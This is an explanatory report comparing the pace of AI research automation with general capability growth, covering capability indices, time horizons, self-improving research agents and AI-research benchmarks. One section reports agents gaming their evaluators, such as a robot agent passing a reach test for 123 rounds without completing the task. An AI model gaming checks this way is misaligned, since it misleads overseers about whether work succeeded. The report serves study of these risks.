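# Relative pace of AI research automation and general capability growth

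## What is being compared and what lagging would mean

AI research automation, which many sources call AI R&D automation, is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The systems that do this work are mostly foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these large models on broad data, and people use them for many different tasks. General capability is how well such a model performs across the whole range of those tasks. AI research is only part of that range, so a model's skill at it may grow at a different pace from its other skills.

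The question originated with I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist. In 1965 he argued that a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Nobody has built Good's machine, but part of the process is now routine. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Full automation of AI research would mean that AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, including those tasks, without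 human labour.

### What AI research consists of

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns mathematics faster when easy problems come before hard ones. Choosing that question over other questions is part of the work. The researcher then designs an experiment with two small models, identical except for the order of their training problems, and a test that neither has seen. Someone writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and watches for crashes. The researcher then interprets the result. A gain of two percentage points might be real, or it might be due to luck or to the particular problems in the test. If it looks real, the team repeats the experiment on larger models, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

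*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages (ideas, design, running and analysis) and includes coding in design. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it by job instead. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The scientists' work depends more on research judgement, which many sources call "research taste" and which means skill at choosing what to investigate and at interpreting results.

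The engineering half of AI research is much easier to test, because testers can check whether code runs. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or setting a research direction.

Their definition of automation is deliberately loose. It includes any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a tool that completes a line of code to a research agent, which is a foundation model with tools and instructions that let it plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps. Knowing that a company "automates AI research" is therefore not very informative without knowing how much it automates.

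### Putting general capability on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually between 0% and 100%. It stops being useful for comparing new models once they all score near 100%, and a very hard benchmark can't be used to compare early models because they all score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a capability index, a single score for general capability. The research group Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

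Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* is how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59%. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same improvement should raise its score from 25% to 72%.

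The fit estimates all three unknown quantities together, using only the scores. This works because the benchmarks overlap. If an old model has taken an arithmetic test and an algebra test, and a newer one has taken the same algebra test and a topology test, the algebra test links the two models. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess.

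Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. So Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore means nothing on its own, but the distance between two models and the speed at which the best score rises are informative.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't cleanly represent general capability, and chose one for simplicity. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the exceptions have a pattern. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that mixes images and text, while Google's Gemini models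 did better than predicted on the latter. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. This matters here because a company could well build such a specialist for AI research.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the deeper objection that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions. This is much as with IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 115 to 130 equals the step from 85 to 100. The objection matters little for the claim that one model is better than another, but more for claims about speed. If ten points near the top of the scale represent a larger real improvement than ten points near the bottom, then progress is accelerating even when the index rises in a straight line.

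### Time horizons

The other common measure, the time horizon, has a natural unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. If *t* is the human time, *h* the time horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the fit has the form

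$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half. If, for illustration, the horizon were two hours and the steepness 0.6, the model would reach an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length METR saw it succeed every time on a third, fail every time on another third, and have mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need far less time.

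*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR has since begun to run short of long tasks. It enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). In May 2026, METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

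The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when the ECI was new, five points on it corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. A steady rise on the index therefore goes with exponential growth in the horizon. If the best score used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, then acceleration, the current growth rate of general capability divided by its earlier growth rate, is 2. At five points per doubling, the horizon would have gone from doubling every four months to doubling every two.

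METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are close to a research engineer's work. Using the time horizon to measure general capability therefore means partly comparing AI research with itself. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends there but very different absolute horizons. The broader index is the safer measure for this comparison, although its units are arbitrary.

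### Measuring automation

Research automation has no index of this kind. One candidate is the share of research tasks that AI does. This is easy to understand but also easy to inflate, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work into tasks. Another is labour uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the speed of researchers' work. An uplift of 2 means that a team does in one month what used to take two. A stricter measure is the share of projects that AI leads. Toner and colleagues suggest a version, the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. Chan and colleagues propose a longer list of measures for companies to track, from staff surveys to the split of spending between people and machines.

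These measures can come apart badly. Imagine a lab where AI takes over eight of ten kinds of task, and those eight used to fill half of the staff's hours. The share of tasks is 80%. If the AI did them instantly and the other half went no faster, uplift would still be only

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2$$

and the share of projects that AI leads could be zero.

### The loop

When capable models do research tasks, researchers work faster and find better algorithms sooner. Those algorithms make the next models more capable, so they can take on more of the research. In the strongest version of this idea, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines, AI systems run the whole cycle themselves, from formulating the question to refining the new system, and each generation builds its successor faster.

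Capability can also rise without automated research. A company can buy more chips and train a larger model by known methods. This increases training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data, which give the same capability for less training compute or more capability for the same amount. Researchers often multiply the two gains together into "effective compute". People made algorithmic progress for decades without AI's help, so improvement without extra compute is not by itself evidence that automated research is improving AI.

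A rise in the index therefore doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tries to account for this in its safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's part in the research rather than extra compute or other inputs. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside group with access to the company, tries to measure such acceleration.

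### Three meanings of lag

To say that research automation "lags" general capability can mean any of three things, and each concerns a different link of the loop.

AI research automation may lag *in skill*, meaning that models are worse at research than at other work. For example, a model might draft contracts and repair software as well as a good professional, but when a lab asks it for a better way to train models, it returns forty variations on known methods, none of which helps. Uneven ability of this sort is common. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at simpler ones. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) still named end-to-end research projects as an obvious gap, although models could already do much of the software work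 around them.

A lag in speed-up would mean that models are good at research tasks but researchers work only a little faster. Suppose a lab's agents write flawless experiment code in minutes, but the staff spend the time they save checking it, and each experiment still waits four days for available chips. The team might then finish eleven experiments a month instead of ten. Toner and colleagues describe a general form of this as Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to limit its overall speed.

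*A lag in progress.* Researchers may speed up a great deal while general capability hardly accelerates. For example, a lab might complete twice as many experiments as last year but need twice as many for each discovery, because it has already made the easy ones. Its best model would then gain 15 points on the index, the same as the year before. Without the extra experiments, its progress would have halved, so a steady growth rate is weak evidence that automation does nothing. Toner and colleagues describe a related scenario, a "fizzle", in which automation keeps spreading but its scientific output is too small to drive further compounding gains, and capability levels off early.

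None of the three implies the others. A model with poor research judgement could still save engineers most of their week, so skill could lag even when uplift is large. Research could also lead: Toner and colleagues allow that the systems which automate AI research might be narrowly optimised for it, which would put them ahead in research and behind in nearly everything else. They use the word "lag" in another sense, for the delay between highly automated research inside AI companies and large effects on the world outside. The length of that delay depends on how readily the systems learn unfamiliar work, and it could continue even while a company had all three links of the loop running at full speed.

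## Tools that design AI systems, from architecture search to research agents

Software that designs AI systems is older than foundation models. Nearly all of it repeats the same cycle of proposing a change, implementing it, training or running the result, scoring it, and then keeping or discarding the change.

In a hypothetical example, a script trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. The score is the model's prediction error on text left out of its training data, and the current script gets 1.000. An agent reads the script and proposes halving the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, to fit more updates into the five minutes. The agent edits one line and starts the run. The error falls to 0.994, so the edited script becomes the starting point for the next proposal. If the error had risen to 1.003, the agent would have restored the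 old line and tried something else.

Luck matters more when choosing the best of many proposals than in a single experiment. Two runs of an identical script might differ by 0.005, almost as much as this gain, so the winner among a hundred proposals may simply be the one with the luckiest run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies of self-improving AI in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They cite a clear example from a project called Athanor, where the winning candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later reruns in 19 of 23 cases.

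### Architecture search

Neural architecture search automates the design of a neural network's layout: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google published an influential version in 2016. A small network, called the controller, generated descriptions of image classifiers. The system trained each classifier, measured its accuracy and used the result as a reward to adjust the controller, so that later proposals tended to be better. One search trained 12,800 classifiers on 800 graphics chips. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of similar design.

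By 2018, sharing trained weights among candidate architectures had reduced the computation needed, so a comparable search could run on one chip in under a day. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, also applied the same cycle to choosing algorithms, preparing data and tuning settings such as the learning rate.

Yet eight researchers designed the transformer by hand in 2017, and nearly all of today's foundation models use it. Part of the reason is that a search can find only combinations of the options it is given. Zoph and Le's controller picked filter sizes and connections for image networks, and no combination of those is a transformer. Another Google team later started a search from the transformer itself. Their Evolved Transformer of 2019 gained 0.7 points on a translation measure at a small size, but its lead narrowed as the models grew. A search has to train many candidates, so it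 has to rely on small models. Training bigger transformers on more data brought far larger improvements than rearranging the layers did.

These tools also improved separately from the models they designed. A better image classifier couldn't improve the controller that had proposed it, because a classifier can't suggest a new kind of layer or fix a bug, so people had to write better search methods themselves.

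### Evolving programs: AlphaEvolve

A language model can propose any change that can be written as code, so the search is no longer limited to a fixed set of options. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better algorithms this way. It pairs a fast Gemini model, which produces many ideas, with a stronger one, which produces fewer but deeper ones.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other code. The system puts earlier programs from its database into a prompt and asks the models to modify them. It compiles and scores each new program, then adds only correct programs with top scores to the database. It also preserves variety, for example in program length, so that the database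 doesn't fill with near-copies of one good idea.

AlphaEvolve improved a program used in Gemini's own training. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which sped up that operation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The 23% is an average gain over heuristics designed by experts, according to *Agentic System for Harder Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By Amdahl's law, the two percentages imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time. Google DeepMind reports that such optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

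This is the loop between research and capability in real use, with a model helping to train its successor. The effect on capability is modest, though. A 1% saving in training time is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it improves the model only about as much as training 1% longer would.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, gives no newer figure for Gemini but describes wider use of the system. Google now regularly uses it in designing its AI chips. It also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. In July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release.

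Those two days don't include all of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would steer it toward valid solutions. They were still doing much of a research scientist's work, deciding what counts as a good result, but they now did it by writing the evaluator.

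### Writing papers and tuning scripts

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, covers more of the research process. It starts from a working template, such as code that trains a small language model. It then proposes ideas, edits the code, runs experiments, writes a paper and has a language model review it. Sakana put the cost at under $15 a paper. The output has no single score, so it can't be compared with AlphaEvolve's 23% gain. The closest comparison with a human baseline came in 2025, when the team submitted three papers from a second version to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One got reviews above the average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and three papers is a small sample.

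Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, uses a much simpler cycle. An agent repeatedly edits a single training script and keeps each edit that improves the score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this the simplest approach of its kind in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. A person writes the instructions in a text file. Each run lasts five minutes on one chip, so the agent can run roughly a hundred experiments overnight. Karpathy started with a script he had already tuned by hand. He reported that after about two days and 700 attempted changes, the agent had found some 20 that helped, and that together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That model is small, but the changes did carry over to it from the still smaller model on which the agent had found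 them.

### Agents that rewrite agents: AIDE²

In all of these cases the tool stays the same while its product improves. A self-modifying agent applies the same cycle of improvement to itself. Srikanth and colleagues at the start-up Weco AI built AIDE² to do this for a research agent. It changes only the agent's scaffolding (often called the harness), which is the code around the model that controls its search, its memory and what goes into each prompt.

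AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine-learning engineering, algorithm design and agent design, each with a fixed dollar budget. The budget covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the agent's code, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and past grades, proposes a rewrite, and keeps it only if the grade goes up. The grade comes from data that the inner agent never sees.

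The main run took eight days and produced the initial agent and 99 proposed rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, got 0.749 on the same test. In two more complete runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

The accepted changes are ordinary engineering improvements. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it tended to keep refining one idea. The final agent splits its work among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. Its prompts also contain a short summary instead of the complete history, which makes them between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

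The gains held up on four benchmarks not used in the selection, where the final agent equalled or beat Weco's production agent. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The results are strong evidence of a better tool but weaker evidence of recursion, because Weco's human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout the run, and the agent being improved never did the revising.

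### The argument that tools keep pace with their models

Every tool since AlphaEvolve consists of a foundation model plus scaffolding. Unlike architecture search, these tools improve when someone swaps in a better model, with no need for a redesign. This suggests that AI research automation shouldn't lag behind general capability growth. Google DeepMind expected AlphaEvolve to improve as language models did, especially as they became better at coding.

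Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a broader version of the case in *Automating AI Research*. He regards architecture search as an early example of letting a machine choose which experiment to vary, and argues that most progress in AI comes from this kind of methodical work, with only occasional flashes of insight. He cites a task that Anthropic gives to each new model, which is to make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times. Timing the code gives a perfect measure of success, so the task shows the argument under favourable conditions.

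Some tools don't work at all until the underlying model is good enough. STOP, an early program for improving programs, could rewrite itself into a better improver when it ran on GPT-4, but the rewritten version didn't help with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, as Chen and colleagues note. In such cases, research automation would jump ahead when general capability crosses a threshold.

But a better model doesn't always make a better tool. When Srikanth and colleagues chose a model for their inner loop, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat the more expensive models they tried, because each ran on the same dollar budget. It also matters how well a model works with its scaffolding. In *The RSI Tax* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tested several self-improvement methods with two models on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites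 an agent's control code, raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 69.7% to 77.5%, while GPT-6 Luna went from 66.3% to 65.2%. That drop is a single task and could easily be noise, but Luna showed no sign of DeepSeek's eight-point gain.

### Where the evaluator fails

The cycle can only be as good as its scoring step, and a better model doesn't fix a bad score. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment in which a model judged its own answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using a different model as a judge only partly solves the problem.

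Stronger optimisation can make the problem worse. In a robotics project covered by the same audit, the test for reaching an object accepted any position within a sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Proposed changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task. In a subtler case, an agent that evolved its own scaffolding scored 92.8 on the tasks that guided its evolution, the highest of any version in the experiment, but on unfamiliar tasks it scored within a point of the agent it started from.

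Gaming of this kind can be reduced. AIDE² kept the agent's feedback separate from its grade, and Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on an unfamiliar family of tasks, writing fast code for graphics chips. Speed-ups in an isolated test failed to carry over to a real training run 55% of the time for the first agent and 32% for the last, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent.

The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that, even with a reliable evaluator, an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. The Cambridge researchers and their partners therefore let the evaluator evolve along with the agent, which brings back the risk that a system grades its own work. Chen and colleagues report that their evolved system for writing proofs beat a human-engineered one only when the grading panel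 included the evolved system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In a separate count of 55 working loops across 22 fields, only two relied on a physical experiment or an expert's opinion. Law and economics had almost no working loops, although models know these subjects about as well as some fields where such loops are common. The tools therefore inherit their models' capability mainly in work that can be scored easily and reliably, such as making training code faster, rather than in work such as deciding which research direction deserves next year's chips.

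### What verification costs

When an agent improves itself, checking a change often uses more tokens than making it. Zhang and colleagues counted every token that agents used to improve themselves, including on failed attempts. For the three most elaborate methods they tested, verification took 75% to 94% of the total. One of these, EvoSkill, keeps a library of skills and retests it as new evidence comes in. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek's model, it used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had, compared with 182 million to do all 89 tasks.

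They compared these methods with a much simpler one, in which the model reviewed its failures after every four tasks and revised one short note to itself, without testing the note. This method matched or beat the accuracy of all three elaborate methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Its lead in accuracy was sometimes only a task or two, so it may not be more accurate than the others, but the difference in token use is too large to be luck.

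These were everyday programming tasks, where a check means running an agent again. In AI research, a check can mean training a model. This is why AIDE²'s designers found that testing a rewrite took far more resources than proposing one, and why the supply of chips for experiments matters so much to how the pace of AI research automation compares with general capability growth.

### Better scaffolding around the same model

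AIDE² held its models fixed, as do many other self-modifying agents, and the gains can still be large. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), an overview by the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, describes an agent called ELITE whose score on a hard programming benchmark rose from 60.0% to 85.6% without any change to its model.

Such a gain feeds back into general capability only if someone uses the improved agent to help train the next model. The next model could also make the improvement redundant. For example, an agent that has learned to summarise its history because long prompts are expensive loses that advantage if long prompts become cheap.

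A few systems do change the model itself. The *MetaRSI* system can change training data and weights as well as scaffolding. Huxiu also describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems, improving over eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing from the procedure or got worse. That fits the idea of a capability threshold for self-improvement, but the experiment falls far short of showing that a model can train a generally better successor.

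### Whether an improved system is better at improving

For progress to compound, an improved agent has to be better at producing the next improvement, and a higher benchmark score doesn't establish that. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which gives the old and new improvers copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. Of the 90 studies in their audit, 26 claimed a better improver, but only four had run this test with matched budgets.

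Many of the others let the improver change in one run and froze it in another. The result in *SelfSearch* (2026) is typical. With the improver frozen, average success on a programming benchmark was 1.7 percentage points lower with a GPT model and 2.9 points lower with a DeepSeek model. This suggests that letting the improver change is useful, but by the middle of such an experiment the two improvers are working on different agents, so the better result may come from a better starting point rather than a better improver.

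Three of the four swap tests favoured the new improver, while the result of the fourth, STOP, depended on the model. The clearest test is in *MetaRSI*. Tan and colleagues made two copies of one system, then had the original improver work on one and a rewritten improver work on the other. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, about 50% more. So at least one rewritten improver has beaten its predecessor in a fair comparison, on coding and science tasks with checkable answers.

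Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, report a larger effect. Their agents have one part that does tasks and another that rewrites the whole agent, including itself. The researchers let these agents evolve on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved only the rewriting part to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, it raised a basic agent's score from zero to 0.620. The original rewriting part typically made no progress in the same number of rounds.

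The basic agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so a good part of the gain may come from fixing that. In a longer test of 200 rounds, with everything free to change, the evolved agents reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The evolved agents clearly had a head start, but that doesn't show they would go on improving faster, and *Hyperagents* states that its results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

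Srikanth and colleagues ran their own version, which they call an ignition test, on AIDE². They took the best agent from the first half of their run and put it in the outer loop, where it had to improve a copy of itself. Weco's human-built production agent did the same job from the same starting point. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The self-improved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built one with 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and they judged that enough further runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. A win would also have covered only one generation. Showing that improvement compounds would require each new agent to beat the one before it at the same job, several times in a row.

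## How well models do AI research compared with other work

If models' skill at AI research lags behind their general capability, they should do worse at it than at other work that people find about equally hard. Testing this means comparing their scores on research tasks with their scores on other tasks. Many scores are now available for both, but they are hard to compare.

Most research benchmarks give an agent something to improve, such as a slow program or a half-trained model, and set its result against a reference, often the work of human experts. A common scale is

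$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{starting result}}{\text{reference result} - \text{starting result}}$$

An agent that achieves nothing gets 0 and one that matches the reference gets 1. What a score of 0.5 means depends on how good the starting point and the reference are.

### The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, used this scale for seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips or repairing a damaged language model. METR had 61 experts attempt the same tasks, usually for eight hours. When agents and experts each had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours each, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours each, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test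 a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained much less from extra time than the experts did.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, also showed a model leading early and people overtaking it later. An agent must reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper without the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model checks how many the agent has met. The best agent scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 model was ahead for roughly the first day, but people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41% in 48 hours, while o1 reached 27%.

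Both results are dated, because they come from models that are about two years old. But they show that a model can outperform people on a two-hour AI research task without outperforming them on a week's work.

CORE-Bench is an easier test of reproduction because the agent is given the paper's code and data. It only has to get the code running and find the right results in the output. Clark reports that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. One of the benchmark's creators then declared it solved.

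MLE-bench, another OpenAI benchmark, consists of 75 old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. By Clark's figures, the best result rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. The later result came from Gemini 3 inside a search program, so some of the rise may come from the scaffolding. But more elaborate scaffolding doesn't reliably help. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks with the same set-up otherwise. A simple agent that kept each improvement and built on it nearly matched the best one, which explored a branching tree of alternatives. The other four did much worse.

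MLE-bench results are now reported on several different scales. Srikanth and colleagues reported average percentiles instead of medals, on a subset of 22 competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised version with 72 problems, which ranks a model's entry among strong machine-made solutions that OpenAI generated in advance with extra computing time. Scores on this version no longer show how a model compares with people.

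### Training a better model

PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. An agent receives a small language model that has had only its basic training, and must make it better at a task such as mathematics or programming. The agent has ten hours and one graphics chip, with no starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI. The result is compared with the version of the same model that its developer trained to follow instructions. In April 2026, models trained by the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, according to Clark, and the developers' versions averaged 51%.

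OpenAI uses a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, with a five-hour limit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model family, reports a score of 50.3% for its largest model, Sol, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.5. The Lite version uses the scale at the start of this section, so 50.3% means that Sol closed about half of the gap between the basic model and the developer's version, not that it nearly matched the human developers' 51%. That is still impressive for five hours on one chip, since the developers had whole teams and far more computing power.

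An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by finding better data, without changing the training method. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate improvements to the method. In each of its ten research projects, an agent gets working code for a different family of training algorithm and has four hours on one chip to improve that algorithm. The agent can test its ideas as often as it likes on an approximate measure that takes little compute, but it submits only its code. The researchers then run the code from scratch, for up to 12 hours where the task involves training, and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent cannot access.

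The average score over 29 configurations of six systems was 0.166, on a scale where a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent scored below the algorithm it started with.

These scores may make the models look worse than they are. A perfect score on one of the tasks requires a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark, which is surely out of reach in 12 hours. Chi and colleagues also had no human experts attempt the tasks, so we don't know whether a good researcher with the same four hours would have scored, say, 0.4 or 0.15.

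The agents' changes are more informative than their scores. Chi and colleagues had a language model sort 263 submissions by what the agent had changed. The agents were told to improve the training algorithm, but in 141 submissions (54%) they changed only how the run went, for example its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. In the other 122, they changed how the model learns by altering the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), the rule for updating the weights, the feedback or the data.

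Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. Part of that difference comes from a single task, and without that task the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems also made such changes more often, so the changes can't explain all of the difference.

Raising the amount of reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Because the habit of leaving the learning method unchanged varies this much with one setting, it is probably not a fixed limit on skill, and it might weaken further as reasoning gets cheaper.

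The best submissions were real research engineering, and the largest gains came where the original method had left obvious room for improvement. One task was to train a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and receives rewards. The original algorithm solved 17% of the puzzles. Agents in five configurations reached 100% by generating puzzles, labelling every step with the best move and training the model to imitate those moves. This method works only because a program can calculate the best move. On supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in building today's models, only two of the 29 configurations measurably beat the original, and the better of them scored 13.8% against the original's 12.7%. Agents did better on preference optimisation, another standard step, where the best result was 62.2% against 42.4% for the original.

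### The developers' own tests

OpenAI combines a private set of AI research tests into an index of recursive self-improvement, the RSI Index. It reported scores of 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?") points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, their weights or the formula, so 57.9% isn't a pass rate or a percentage of the way to self-improvement.

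OpenAI published four individual scores alongside the index. Three measure how well models debug research experiments, write fast code for OpenAI's own chips, and speed up the training of a small language model (a test called NanoGPT). The fourth is for PostTrainBench Lite.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
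| Code for OpenAI's chips | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.7% | 1.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

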